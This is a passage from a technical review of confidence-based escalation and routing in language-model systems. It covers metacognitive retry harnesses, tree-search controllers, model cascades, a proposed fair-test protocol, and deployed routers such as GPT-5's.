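Elenjical, Kavuri and Varma (2026), in *Think²*, tested a controller whose only input is the question. Before answering, the model itself labels the question FAST or SLOW, without giving a confidence score. It then gets an ordinary prompt for FAST questions and a longer one for SLOW questions, with instructions to plan, monitor and evaluate its work based on the psychologist Ann Brown's account of how people regulate their thinking.

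With Llama-3 8B, the controller often chose badly. On CorrectBench, a test of diagnosing errors, the model scored 52.9% with the ordinary prompt and 68.1% with the long prompt on every question, but only 57.3% when the controller chose between them. On GSM8K, the long prompt lowered accuracy from 80.7% to 69.6%. The controller also scored 69.6%, so it apparently labelled every problem SLOW. Elenjical and colleagues think the controller relied on how complex a question looked, and they suggest using the model's uncertainty to decide when to escalate. Their study and IDPR used different models and tasks, so comparing their results directly can't show how much seeing the answer helps.

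### The metacognitive harness

Cao and colleagues used confidence to decide when Claude Sonnet 4.6 should try a problem again. Their "metacognitive harness" uses the model's feeling-of-knowing and judgment-of-learning scores. The model gives a short written reason with each score.

Before using the harness, the researchers tested nine models on the diagnostic set of 100 problems, none of which appeared in the later tests. They required an AUROC of at least 0.60 and an ECE of at most 0.15 for each of the two scores and for a classifier that combined them. Only Sonnet 4.6 met all six requirements, so they used it for the main experiment. These requirements may be stricter than necessary, because the harness uses the classifier to decide when to stop and so doesn't need well-calibrated raw scores. MiniMax M2.7 failed because its raw scores were badly calibrated, but its classifier had an ECE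 of 0.080 and an AUROC of 0.856, compared with an AUROC of 0.757 for Sonnet 4.6.

The classifier is a support vector machine, which fits a boundary between right and wrong answers on a plot of the two scores. Cao and colleagues tried 134 versions for each model on the same 100 problems and kept the one with the best cross-validated AUROC, which probably makes the reported AUROC slightly too high.

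The harness then handles each problem as follows:

1. The model gives its feeling-of-knowing score without doing any working.
2. It solves the problem and gives a judgment-of-learning score for its answer.
3. If the classifier accepts the answer, the harness stops. Otherwise the model tries again, up to a total of four attempts.
4. If there was more than one attempt, a separate call to a language model selects one of them, and the harness returns that answer unchanged.

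Each retry prompt includes the model's earlier answers, its confidence in them and its reasons for doubt, along with an instruction to try a different method. The prompt leaves out the earlier reasoning, which might lead the model to repeat the same mistake. The selector receives the reasoning and the answers in random order, but not the confidence scores. Cao and colleagues withhold the scores because these varied little between attempts at the same problem, with a median standard deviation of 0.048, compared with 0.270 across problems. The scores can therefore help identify hard problems but are of little use for choosing between answers to the same problem.

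One question was about which present-day Vietnamese province was the site of the Ming general Mu Sheng's first major defeat. The model's feeling-of-knowing score was 0.30, and its first judgment of learning was 0.18. It gave a different province on each of four attempts, and the selector correctly chose the second, Nam Dinh. Telling the model to try something different each time can make it replace a correct answer with a wrong one, as happened here on the third attempt.

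The main test used 1,859 questions: 668 expert-level questions in science and other subjects, 388 programming problems and 803 problems with images. The table compares the harness with other ways of using more computation. In Self-Refine, the model criticizes its answer and may revise it. Budget forcing adds a word such as "Wait" when the model would otherwise stop early. The aggregator is a language model that reads four independent attempts and gives a final answer.

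| Method | Accuracy | At least one attempt right | Attempts per question | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 48.3% | 48.3% | 1.0 | $0.29 |
| Self-Refine | 52.4% | 56.6% | 1.5 | $0.45 |
| Budget forcing | 51.5% | 51.5% | 1.0 | $0.67 |
| Four attempts and aggregator | 53.7% | 60.5% | 4.0 | $1.42 |
| Harness | 56.9% | 62.2% | 2.4 | $0.78 |

The harness was the most accurate method and cost just over half as much as four attempts with an aggregator. But each additional right answer cost about $3.90 with Self-Refine, $5.70 with the harness and $21 with the aggregator.

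The gains were largest where the model was least confident. Accuracy rose from 16% to 42% on low-confidence problems and from 36% to 55% on medium-confidence ones, but fell from 67% to 64% on high-confidence ones. The pattern was similar for programming, where accuracy rose by 19.6 points on hard problems and fell by 0.7 points on easy ones.

### How much of the harness's gain comes from the gate

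The harness scored 3.2 points higher than four attempts with an aggregator. About 1.7 points came from producing a right answer more often (62.2% against 60.5%), and the other 1.5 from discarding fewer right answers when choosing the final one. But the two methods also differ in their prompts, retries and selectors, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the gate contributed.

A better test retries at random and keeps everything else the same. Cao and colleagues did this on a sample of 100 questions, with the same average number of attempts and so roughly the same amount of computation. They also changed other parts of the harness one at a time.

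| Version | Accuracy | Attempts per question |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 44.0% | 1.0 |
| Full harness | 47.0% | 2.58 |
| Random retries | 45.7% | 2.58 |
| Gate uses only the score after each attempt | 45.0% | 2.83 |
| Gate uses only the score before solving | 42.0% | 3.06 |
| Retries see nothing from earlier attempts | 45.0% | 4.00 |
| Retries also see the earlier reasoning | 40.0% | 3.09 |
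| Four attempts, keep the most confident | 44.0% | 4.00 |
| Four attempts, keep the last | 40.0% | 4.00 |

Random retries gained 1.7 points over a single attempt, and the gate added another 1.3. On these figures, more than half of the gain came from extra attempts and selection. But 1.3 points is about one question in 100, and the 95% interval for the full harness runs from 37% to 57%, so the gate might add several points or nothing. The full harness also gained only 3.0 points on this sample, compared with 8.6 in the main test, which had no random-retry baseline. Cao and colleagues conclude that their gains depend on the gate and not just on more attempts, but this sample is too small to establish that.

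The evidence that the gate recognized reliable answers is stronger. When it stopped after one attempt, the answer was right 76.7% of the time, compared with 42.6% when stopping was random. The gate had a limited effect on accuracy because retries rarely helped. Four attempts produced at least one right answer on only 53 of the 100 questions, so retries could have corrected at most 9 of the original 56 errors.

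The benefit of showing the model its earlier doubts is also uncertain, since it rests on a difference of two questions (47.0% against 45.0%). Results from AI agents are mixed too. On computer tasks such as online shopping, *VRL-Bench* (2026) tested three methods that record lessons from failed attempts against starting again. With six attempts allowed, no method beat starting again in every one of the six combinations of model and task.

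Another alternative to retrying is to let the model reason for longer the first time. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) found that rechecking only selected answers led the model to change far fewer right answers to wrong ones. But allowing a longer first attempt used compute more efficiently on both of its benchmarks. Many of the recoverable failures were answers that had hit a length limit, which a higher limit fixes directly. In the experiment by Cao and colleagues, budget forcing used nearly as much compute as the harness and gained much less. A longer first attempt is probably better when the model has reached its length limit, and a new attempt when it has taken a wrong approach.

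### Scoring and repairing unfinished reasoning

A controller can also step in before the model reaches an answer. In *CoT²-Meta*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) had a language model develop several partial solutions at once, as branches of a tree. The same model rates each step from 0 to 1 for relevance, for logic, and for whether it corrects an earlier mistake. The controller gives these ratings weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, averages the result over all the steps, and combines it with the model's confidence in the whole solution:

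value = 0.4 × confidence + 0.6 × average step score

The controller drops a branch whose value is below 0.35 and stops the search when one reaches 0.90. If a step scores below 0.5, it keeps the earlier steps and has the model rewrite the rest. Every model call, including those for scoring, counts towards a fixed budget, which was 16 calls per question in the main tests.

This formula seems to penalize solutions that contain no mistakes. If such a solution gets zero for correcting mistakes, its average step score can't exceed 0.7, and its value can't exceed 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.82, which is too low to stop the search. The controller used an average of 15.2 of its 16 calls, so it evidently rarely stopped early.

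Ma and colleagues measured calibration on 500 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. They compared their system with 16 independent samples and with two other tree searches, and asked for confidence in the final solution in the same way for every method. AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, is the average error rate over all levels of coverage, so lower is better.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AURC |
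|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 16 samples | 62.1% | 0.158 | 0.235 | 0.278 |
| Tree of Thoughts | 68.7% | 0.124 | 0.205 | 0.224 |
| ReST-MCTS | 74.2% | 0.092 | 0.154 | 0.162 |
| CoT²-Meta | 77.1% | 0.035 | 0.126 | 0.108 |

Some of this improvement would follow from higher accuracy alone. If a system states 90% confidence on every answer, raising its accuracy from 70% to 80% halves its ECE, though its confidence is no more informative than before. But accuracy doesn't explain all of the improvement, because CoT²-Meta was 2.9 points more accurate than ReST-MCTS while its ECE was 5.7 points lower. CoT²-Meta also ranked its answers better. With a random ranking, AURC equals the overall error rate, which was 0.229 for CoT²-Meta and 0.258 for ReST-MCTS. CoT²-Meta's AURC was 47% of its error rate, and ReST-MCTS's was 63%.

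The accuracy figures are hard to interpret. The main results table gives CoT²-Meta 92.8% on MATH with 16 calls, while the calibration table gives 77.1%. A single chain of reasoning scores 78.5% in one part of the paper and 50.2% in another. The 500 problems may be a harder subset, but each method's average token count is identical in both places (5,280 for CoT²-Meta and 1,929 for the single chain), which would be unlikely if the sets of problems differed.

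Ma and colleagues tested the repair step against a better control than is used for most methods in this area. They let a version without repair use the same number of tokens for more search.

| Version | Accuracy | Tokens | Wrong solutions fixed | Right solutions spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 73.4% | 4,650 | – | – |
| No repair, more search | 74.6% | 5,290 | – | – |
| Repair every solution | 74.8% | 6,920 | 18.2% | 31.4% |
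| Repair selected solutions | 77.1% | 5,280 | 42.5% | 11.6% |

Selective repair gained 3.7 points. About 1.2 of these came from the extra tokens, and 2.5, or 12 to 13 problems, came from the repairs themselves. Repairing every solution helped little because the model often broke solutions that were already correct. The step scores helped mainly because the controller could use them to decide which solutions to leave alone.

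Ma and colleagues also used the final confidence as a gate. When it was below 0.6, which happened on 20% of the problems, the system made another 16 calls. This raised accuracy from 77.1% to 79.1%, or 10 more correct answers from 100 escalated problems. Raising the threshold to 0.8 escalated another 100 problems but added only one or two correct answers, for a score of 79.4% with an average of 22.4 calls per problem. Giving every problem more calls might have done just as well. CoT²-Meta scored 82.4% with 32 calls per problem, and if accuracy rises steadily with each proportional increase in calls, it would score about 79.7% with 22.4. The gate was therefore worthwhile only at the lower threshold.

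### Fewer errors and better calibration

The evidence that these gates reduce errors is stronger than the evidence that they improve calibration. Confidence-gated reasoning and IDPR both got more answers right than random escalation of the same number of questions. The harness did too, but by a margin too small to be sure of. None of these three studies reports whether confidence in the final answers became more accurate. The harness leaves Sonnet 4.6 unchanged and uses its scores only to decide whether to continue. Of the four systems, only CoT²-Meta has results for both errors and calibration, and they don't isolate which part of the controller improved calibration.

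Longer reasoning can make a model's confidence less reliable. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) describes models that give a quick prediction and reason further if their confidence is below 0.9. With the 9-billion-parameter model, this raised accuracy by 1.0 percentage point on new examples of the kind used in training, as much as reasoning about every example did. However, the predictions that followed reasoning were somewhat overconfident. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) proposes that longer reasoning causes overconfidence by making a model's argument more consistent with itself, which raises the model's reported confidence whether or not the argument is right.

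Reasoning may also make a model's confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, which rescaling can't fix. *When Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images. On POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about which objects a picture contains, the spread of probability over the possible answers was a useful signal of correctness when a model answered directly. Keeping the most certain 63% of its answers gave 96.7% accuracy. In a model that reasoned first, the same signal had an AUROC of 0.492, no better than chance. A signal taken from the reasoning text worked better, giving 93.8% accuracy with about the same share of answers kept.

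These results matter when a system uses confidence again after escalation, for example to decide whether a person should check the answer. A stated confidence of 90% may correspond to lower accuracy for answers that followed long reasoning than for direct answers. An operator therefore needs to test and calibrate the signal separately for each kind of answer, and may need a different signal after long reasoning.

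## Tests of escalation between models: baselines, depth and changed data

In *FrugalGPT* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou introduced learned cascades of language models, which query models in order of increasing cost until an answer scores high enough. According to *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, FrugalGPT greatly reduced cost at the same quality.

Researchers have since proposed many other signals for deciding when to escalate, and a careless test can make a poor signal look good. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* describes five errors in such tests. Three researchers at Cisco found most of them in their own results while testing semantic entropy, a signal based on agreement among samples. The small model answers each question 10 times, and a separate model groups two answers together if each implies the other. The score is 0 if all 10 answers fall into one group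 and 1 if every answer means something different. Groups of 7, 2 and 1 answers give a score of 0.35. The gate escalates the questions with the highest scores.

### Predicting errors or predicting gains

A signal can predict the small model's errors, or it can predict where the large model would fix them. Reporting a score without naming the target is the first of the five errors. The researchers gave 250 school arithmetic problems from GSM8K to two versions of Gemma 3, with 1 billion and 12 billion parameters. These counts follow from their percentages:

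| | Large model right | Large model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Small model right | 71 | 22 |
| Small model wrong | 50 | 107 |

The small model made 157 errors, but the large model could fix only 50 of them. Semantic entropy predicted the errors with an AUROC of 0.871 and the fixable errors with an AUROC of 0.734. The gap was wider on synthetic arithmetic problems, where the AUROC was 0.83 to 0.87 for errors and 0.61 to 0.67 for fixable errors. The small model's answers vary on problems that neither model can solve, as well as on those that the large model can solve.

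The researchers consider fixable errors an unfair prediction target, because the small model's samples contain no direct information about the large model. That explains the lower score, but an operator pays for every escalation, whether or not it helps. The table shows the results of escalating the 141 problems with the highest entropy.

| | Entropy gate | Random escalation | Large model for everything |
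|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 141 | 141 | 250 |
| Errors repaired | 45 | 28 | 50 |
| Right answers spoiled | 6 | 12 | 22 |
| Right either way | 13 | 40 | 71 |
| Wrong either way | 77 | 60 | 107 |
| Accuracy | 52.8% | 43.5% | 48.4% |

The gate beat the large model because it kept 16 of the 22 correct answers from the small model that the large model would have replaced with wrong ones. But it also escalated more problems that neither model could solve than random choice did. The researchers picked this setting using results on the same 250 problems, so the reported accuracy is probably a little too high.

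A developer can also train a gate on gains instead of errors. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) tests both approaches with eight language models and five benchmarks. The table gives the average improvement, in percentage points, of a two-model cascade over the best single model within the same budget.

| Input to the gate | Trained to predict errors | Trained to predict gains |
|---|---|---|
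| Token probabilities | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| Embedding of the question and answer | 4.1 | 5.6 |

Training the gates on gains helped, especially with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. However, the two targets used different kinds of regression, which may explain part of the difference. The average certainty of the token probabilities, which requires no training, did about as well as either gain-trained gate, at 5.5 points.

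### How much the question alone reveals

The second error is leaving out a baseline that would show whether a signal only tracks how hard a question looks. In the synthetic arithmetic problems, difficulty was the number of digits multiplied by the number of operations, which a short program can compute from the question without calling any model. The Cisco researchers used this number as an escalation signal and compared how well it and semantic entropy predicted the small model's errors.

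| Problems | AUROC of semantic entropy | AUROC of difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, first run | 0.830 | 0.839 |
| Synthetic, second run | 0.867 | 0.830 |
| GSM8K, 250 problems | 0.871 | 0.649 |
| GSM8K, 150 other problems | 0.863 | 0.621 |

The two synthetic runs used the same 96 problems and the same models, so the difference of 0.037 between their entropy scores came from random sampling alone. Although an AUROC of 0.83 had looked like a success, the entropy of ten answers from the small model was neither clearly better nor clearly worse as a signal than the number of digits.

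Entropy did far better than difficulty on GSM8K, where difficulty was measured by the number of calculation steps in the reference solution. That number would not be available to a gate in advance. The researchers call this baseline an upper bound on what difficulty could offer, but that claim is too strong because the number of steps is only one aspect of difficulty, and a problem's wording might reveal others.

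Another of their experiments comes closer to testing the text alone. They stored 150 GSM8K problems with both models' results, found the stored problems most similar in text to each new one, and used a vote over those problems' results to decide whether to escalate. This predicted the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.607, compared with 0.872 for entropy. Entropy therefore seems to add a lot on GSM8K, though a predictor trained on thousands of problems might narrow the gap.

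Predicting gains from escalation requires a different treatment of difficulty, because escalation helps most on problems of middling difficulty. Both models solve the easiest problems and fail the hardest. Ranking GSM8K problems by difficulty predicted gains hardly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.522. The researchers also tried scoring each problem by how often escalation helped on others of similar difficulty. This did no better on GSM8K, but they recommend reporting both baselines and requiring a signal to beat the higher one.

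### Headroom, cost and generalization

The third error is running a test in which even a perfect gate could barely beat the large model. On the 96 synthetic problems, the large model got 63 right and a perfect gate would have got 65. The researchers conclude that such a benchmark can't show that a gate is useful. This is true if the aim is to beat the large model's accuracy, but not if it is to save computation, because the perfect gate would have escalated only 28 of the 96 problems.

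They also rejected PopQA, a set of questions about obscure facts, after a small preliminary test in which both models were wrong on 72% of the questions. They argue that these questions need a search tool, not a larger model. But the large model got 28% right and the small one 12%, so escalation could still have more than doubled the small model's accuracy. An earlier version of the test had scored the large model at only 12%, because the marking program read just the last sentence of each answer.

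Ignoring what the signal itself costs is the fourth error. Suppose an answer from the large model costs γ times as much as one from the small model. A gate that takes k samples and escalates a share r of the questions costs k + rγ per question. It is cheaper than using the large model for everything only if

γ > k/(1 − r)

With 10 samples and 56% escalation, γ has to be about 23 for the gate to break even with the large model. If the larger Gemma model, which has 12 times as many parameters, also needs 12 times as much compute, the gate uses 16.7 units per question, 39% more than the large model alone. Five samples gave nearly the same AUROC as ten, but with three it fell to 0.791. At 55% escalation, a gate with five samples used 11.6 units, slightly less than the large model, and was more accurate, getting 52.0% of the problems right.

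The fifth error is generalizing from one dataset. Token probabilities predicted the small model's errors worse than chance on synthetic arithmetic (AUROC 0.43) but better than chance on GSM8K (0.65). The method based on similar stored problems predicted the large model's success with an AUROC of 0.908 on synthetic arithmetic but only 0.518 on GSM8K. The researchers had expected this drop. A problem's difficulty could be predicted almost exactly from its nearest neighbours on the synthetic data (rank correlation 0.98), but much less accurately on GSM8K (0.23). The researchers' good result for semantic entropy also comes from only one dataset and one pair of models.

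### How many models a cascade needs

Bouchard tested whether a longer cascade helps more than a single escalation, using models ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, nine escalation signals and 500 budgets. For each budget, Bouchard chose the models and thresholds on half the questions, tested them on the other half, and repeated this with 50 random splits.

Two-model cascades were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model within the same budget, depending on the benchmark and signal. Allowing three, four or five models brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons, and the largest improvement was 0.43 points. Overfitting partly explains this, because longer cascades have more thresholds to tune. Even when Bouchard chose and tested the cascades on the same questions, a third model added at most 0.9 points at any budget.

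Averaged over the budgets, a single model never did better than a two-model cascade. Part of the cascade's advantage comes from using more of the budget, which has nothing to do with confidence. Suppose one model uses 1 unit per question and gets 60% right, another uses 10 units and gets 90% right, and the budget is 5.5 units per question. Only the first model fits the budget, so the best single model gets 60%. A cascade that runs the first model on every question and escalates a random 45% to the second uses 1 + 4.5 = 5.5 units on average and gets 73.5%.

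Choosing one model directly is better when the gate would escalate nearly everything. In this example, a cascade that escalates more than 90% of questions costs more than the large model alone. A single model can also do better when a cascade has poorly placed thresholds or must meet other constraints, as in Sun and colleagues' test of CompCRC.

Bouchard also derived a formula for how much a signal improves on random escalation, averaged over all escalation rates. For two models with accuracies a₁ and a₂, it is

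average gain = a₁(1 − a₁)(AUROC₁ − ½) − a₂(1 − a₂)(AUROC₂ − ½)

AUROC₁ measures how well the small model's confidence predicts whether the small model is right, and AUROC₂ measures how well the same confidence predicts whether the large model is right. With the GSM8K figures for semantic entropy, the formula gives a gain of 8.7 − 3.5 = 5.2 points. If entropy had not predicted the large model's correctness at all, the gain would have been 8.7 points. A signal that mostly reflects difficulty raises both terms, so they partly cancel.

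This also helps explain why a third model added so little. Bouchard simulated confidence scores with an AUROC of 0.9, higher than any of the real ones. When the scores depended only on whether the current model was right, a third model added 0.4 to 1.1 points on four of the five benchmarks. The gains disappeared when the scores also reflected difficulty that the models shared, even though the AUROC was still 0.9.

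### Training the small model to defer

Rabanser, Rauschmayr and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What I Don't Know*, tried to improve the signal by changing the small model. Their method, Gatekeeper, takes a model that has already learned the task and trains it further to minimize

α × (error on examples it gets right) + (1 − α) × (distance from equal probabilities on examples it gets wrong)

When the model answers an example correctly, training raises the probability of that answer. If the model gets a four-option question wrong with probabilities of 85%, 5%, 5% and 5%, training pushes all four towards 25%. A low α puts more weight on reducing confidence in wrong answers.

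Rabanser and colleagues measured the result with a deferral score. They plotted the cascade's accuracy at every escalation rate, took the area between this curve and the line for random escalation, and divided it by the same area for an ideal gate. A score of 0 means no better than random, and 1 is perfect. Gatekeeper raised the score in tests with images and text. On the harder version of ARC, a set of science questions, the score rose about tenfold, so without Gatekeeper training it was at most about 0.1. Asking the model to be less confident, or to answer "N" when unsure, didn't reliably help.

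Training with a low α also made the small model less accurate. In *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations*, Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann (2026) show how much this can matter. They trained Gatekeeper cascades on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small images with 10 and 100 classes, and kept the confidence threshold at 0.7.

| α | CIFAR-10: deferral score | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-100: deferral score | CIFAR-100: accuracy |
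|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.861 | 58.4% | 0.986 | 68.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.743 | 90.0% | 0.748 | 72.9% |
| 0.9 | 0.686 | 92.2% | 0.667 | 74.4% |
| Large model alone | – | 94.1% | – | 77.1% |

On both datasets, the cascade with the best deferral score had the lowest accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it was less accurate than the small model alone, which got 75.2%. The deferral score compares a gate with the ideal gate for the same small model, so it doesn't fall just because that model has become worse. It also averages over every escalation rate, while a cascade runs at one threshold.

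Mitra and colleagues also report that the CIFAR-100 cascade produced a tenth of the large model's carbon emissions. This doesn't fit their other figures. The cascade escalated about 79% of the ordinary images, so it should have used at least that share of the large model's energy.

### Changed data

A camera in use may produce blurred or noisy images that the developers never tested. Mitra and colleagues added noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions to the test images without changing the threshold. They found three ways for a cascade to fail.

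The confidence signal can become unreliable even when the large model remains accurate. The large model was 84% accurate with the mildest noise on CIFAR-10, but the cascade reached at most about 58% under noise. Its deferral score fell from 0.686 to about 0.35, so it kept many wrong answers that the large model could have corrected.

The two models can also fail together. Under the heaviest noise on CIFAR-100, each was less than 10% accurate, so no gate could have helped much. Improving the gate's signal addresses the problem on CIFAR-10, but the failure on CIFAR-100 requires a more robust large model.

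The most misleading failure occurred on sequences of 30 images that changed gradually. On CIFAR-10, the cascade's accuracy fell from 92% to between 80% and 85%. The small model had become more confident as it became less accurate, so the escalation rate also fell, from 50.5% to between 34% and 39%. An operator who tracked only computation would have seen this as an improvement. The cascade also looked stable, because its answers varied less from one image to the next than they did on ordinary images.

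People can also craft inputs that force a gate to escalate, which raises the operator's costs.

### A gate for recognizing emotions

*When to Call an LLM* (Udayagiri, Chouhan and colleagues, 2026) tests a gate for call-centre software that labels the emotion in each remark. These labels can help staff or decide when to transfer a call. The researchers work at Five9, which sells such software. Their fast solver is a set of decision-tree models that takes less than 10 milliseconds per remark. The gate calls GPT-4o-mini if the fast solver's highest class probability is below a threshold. The table gives F1 averaged over the emotions, weighted by how common each one is, and the cost per million remarks.

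| | Acted dialogues (IEMOCAP) | TV drama (MELD) | Video blogs (CMU-MOSI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share escalated | 45.4% | 57.5% | 58.6% |
| F1, fast solver | 0.595 | 0.561 | 0.725 |
| F1, GPT-4o-mini | 0.536 | 0.631 | 0.814 |
| F1, gate | 0.620 | 0.643 | 0.824 |
| Cost, GPT-4o-mini | $170 | $99 | $138 |
| Cost, gate | $82 | $61 | $85 |
| ECE of the fast solver | 0.038 | 0.025 | 0.046 |

The gate had the highest F1 on all three datasets, but its advantage on the video blogs could easily be chance (p = 0.38). Udayagiri and colleagues chose each threshold on the test data. When they simulated choosing it from only 200 labelled remarks, the gate still beat both solvers in 76% to 88% of trials. The reported costs seem to leave out running the fast solver on the remarks that the gate escalates. Including this would add about $5 or $6 per million.

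The fast solver has serious gaps despite its low ECE. On the video blogs it never chose "neutral", and on the TV drama it chose disgust or fear for only two of the 118 remarks that expressed them. GPT-4o-mini recognized these classes much more often. The gate improved results because the two solvers made different mistakes.

When the researchers replaced the fast solver with a stronger neural network, the gain on the acted dialogues was no longer statistically significant. They also trained that network three times for the video blogs, using the same threshold each time. In one setup, the share of remarks escalated ranged from 19% to 82% across the three runs.

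### Escalating in the middle of an answer

The cascades above escalate only after the small model finishes. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, proposes that an AI agent should hand over as soon as it is likely to fail. After every token, the controller updates its estimate of the chance that the finished answer will be right. Suppose this chance starts at 60%, or odds of 3 to 2. If the next token's uncertainty is at a level twice as common in failed answers as in successful ones, the odds halve to 3 to 4, or a 43% chance.

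Shaikh's simulation sets the large model's accuracy at 90%. It counts each escalation as 0.15 errors and each of the small model's 40 tokens as 0.002 errors. Once the answer is complete, the benefit rule applies, and the controller should escalate if the estimate is below 90% − 15% = 75%. A simple rule for earlier tokens compares escalating now with finishing the answer. It adds the penalty for the remaining tokens, so the threshold after the first token is 75% + 39 × 0.2% = 82.8%. This rule escalates too early, and it escalated 62% of questions after the first token.

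The optimal rule also accounts for the fact that another token takes little compute and may resolve the uncertainty. Its threshold stays between 2% and 8% until the last token, then jumps to 75%. In the simulation, it got 96.0% of questions right, compared with 93.4% for the simple rule, and used less compute. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions, including that each token provides independent evidence.

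Shaikh also tested the idea on 257 short programming tasks with two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder. The 1.5-billion-parameter version solved 62.3% of the tasks, and the 7-billion-parameter version solved 80.9%. This test used a constant threshold instead of the optimal rule.

| | Accuracy | Tokens, relative to the small model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Gate that waits for the full answer | 75.0% | 1.41 |
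| Gate that can interrupt | 74.7% | 0.98 |

The interrupting gate escalated 37% of the tasks, on average 29% of the way through the answer. Escalating the same share at random would give about 69%, so the signal was useful. But token counts ignore the larger model's greater compute per token. If compute per token is proportional to model size and all answers are about equally long, the interrupting gate uses roughly 1.9 times the compute of the small model alone and the waiting gate 2.9 times, so interrupting would still save about a third.

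An early decision relies on weaker evidence. The AUROC of the running estimate rose from 0.51 at the start of the answer to 0.76 at the end. Shaikh argues that calibrating this estimate matters more than improving the decision rule, and proves that the estimate's average error bounds the loss from wrong decisions. The error here is the gap between each estimate and the best one possible from the same evidence, and keeping it small is a much stricter requirement than a low ECE.

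### Choosing between models by their records

Some systems choose between two models that need about the same amount of computation. *Metacognitive Sensitivity for Test-Time Dynamic Model Selection* does this for image classifiers using meta-d′, a measure from psychology of how well confidence tracks correctness. For each image, a learning algorithm uses both models' current confidence and recent meta-d′ to pick one model's answer, then receives feedback on whether that answer was right.

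In each of four pairs of models, the combined system was 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than the better model after 1,000 images from CIFAR-10. For two pairs of models that process both images and text, the gains were 0.1 and 1.0 points after 4,000 images. The experiment has no version that uses confidence without meta-d′, so possibly none of these gains come from meta-d′. The system also needs the true label after every choice, which few operators would have, and it runs both models on every image, so it saves no computation.

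### A protocol for a fair test

1. Choose the models, signal and threshold on one set of questions and report results on another. Give confidence intervals, and repeat the test on at least one other dataset.
2. Compare the gate with each model alone, with random escalation of the same share of questions, and with a predictor that sees only the question's text. Include plain token probabilities if the new signal is more complicated.
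3. Compare systems at the same total cost. Count every sample, the controller, and the small model's work on questions that the gate escalates, and weight tokens by each model's price.
4. Count the errors that escalation repaired and the right answers it spoiled, as well as the questions that both models got right or both got wrong.
5. Test the gate on changed data without resetting the threshold. Report the escalation rate and the accuracy of each model alongside the accuracy of the whole system.

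## Deployed products: automatic routing, adjustable reasoning and guessing

Companies that sell language models have to decide which requests get longer reasoning, but they publish much less about their methods than academic researchers do. OpenAI built a router that chooses between a fast model and a reasoning model. Anthropic and Google let one model adjust how long it reasons.

### The signals that companies disclose

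OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 as a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chose between them. The *GPT-5 system card* lists the router's inputs as conversation type, complexity, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this", but it doesn't list confidence.

OpenAI kept training the router on when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and measured correctness. From correctness, the router could learn where the reasoning model does better, which is what the benefit rule requires. Switches and preferences mostly measure satisfaction. A user who doesn't notice a mistake has no reason to switch models, and may prefer a quick wrong answer to a slow right one.

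Once users reached their usage limit, smaller "mini" versions of the two models answered their remaining questions, regardless of difficulty.

Anthropic's equivalent, adaptive thinking, has no separate router. It arrived with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, according to CallSphere's *Claude's Adaptive Thinking Lets AI Decide When Deep Reasoning Is Worth It*. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* says the model evaluates each request and reasons where "it judges reasoning will help". Taken literally, this is closer to the benefit rule than to a confidence gate, because it concerns the gain from reasoning and not the chance of an error. But the wording doesn't show whether the model uses anything like a confidence score. AWS's Claude documentation, *Adaptive thinking*, mentions only the complexity of the request.

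Developers can influence whether Claude reasons by setting an effort level, writing instructions in the system prompt, or adding guidance to a single message. At the default level, high, Claude almost always reasons, but at lower levels it may skip reasoning on simpler problems. Anthropic explains that the effort level affects all the tokens the model uses, including the final text and tool calls, so it isn't purely a threshold for reasoning. The older thinking budget limited only the reasoning, and some later models, including Claude Opus 4.7, reject a manual budget, according to AWS.

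Google introduced its version, called dynamic thinking, with Gemini 2.5, which adjusts how much it reasons to the complexity of the request unless the developer sets a budget. Gemini 4 also has selectable levels of reasoning.

Both designs leave monitoring and control inside one model. The behavioural tests described earlier give some reason to doubt that a model will make good use of information about its own accuracy. A company could test this by comparing adaptive reasoning with reasoning applied to the same share of requests chosen at random.

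### The GPT-5 router from launch to rollback

The router had a bad start, partly because OpenAI withdrew its older models from ChatGPT at the same time. Willison (2025) noted that old chats with GPT-4o opened in GPT-5, and those with the reasoning model o3 opened in GPT-5 Thinking, with no transition period. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers, and by August 12 all paying users could select it from the menu.

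Fortune (2025) reported that developers complained of worse performance from GPT-5 and that many critics blamed the router. Many users had assumed that GPT-5 was a single model. The Decoder reported complaints that the routing was opaque and didn't always pick the most capable version. Some users suspected OpenAI of steering expensive requests to cheaper models.

These complaints are weak evidence about how often the router chose badly. A user sees one answer and can't tell whether the other model would have done better. People who missed GPT-4o's manner would have been unhappy even if the router had always chosen well.

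OpenAI responded by adding a menu with three modes (Auto, Fast and Thinking) so users could override the router. It also raised the limit on Thinking to 3,000 messages a week, and ChatGPT switched to a mini model when a user reached that limit.

In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a second kind of routing, for safety. When a conversation touched on sensitive or emotional topics, ChatGPT could switch to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for such conversations. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement quoted by Willison that the switch applied to individual messages and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. Here the slower model is used to give a more careful response, regardless of how likely the fast model is to be right.

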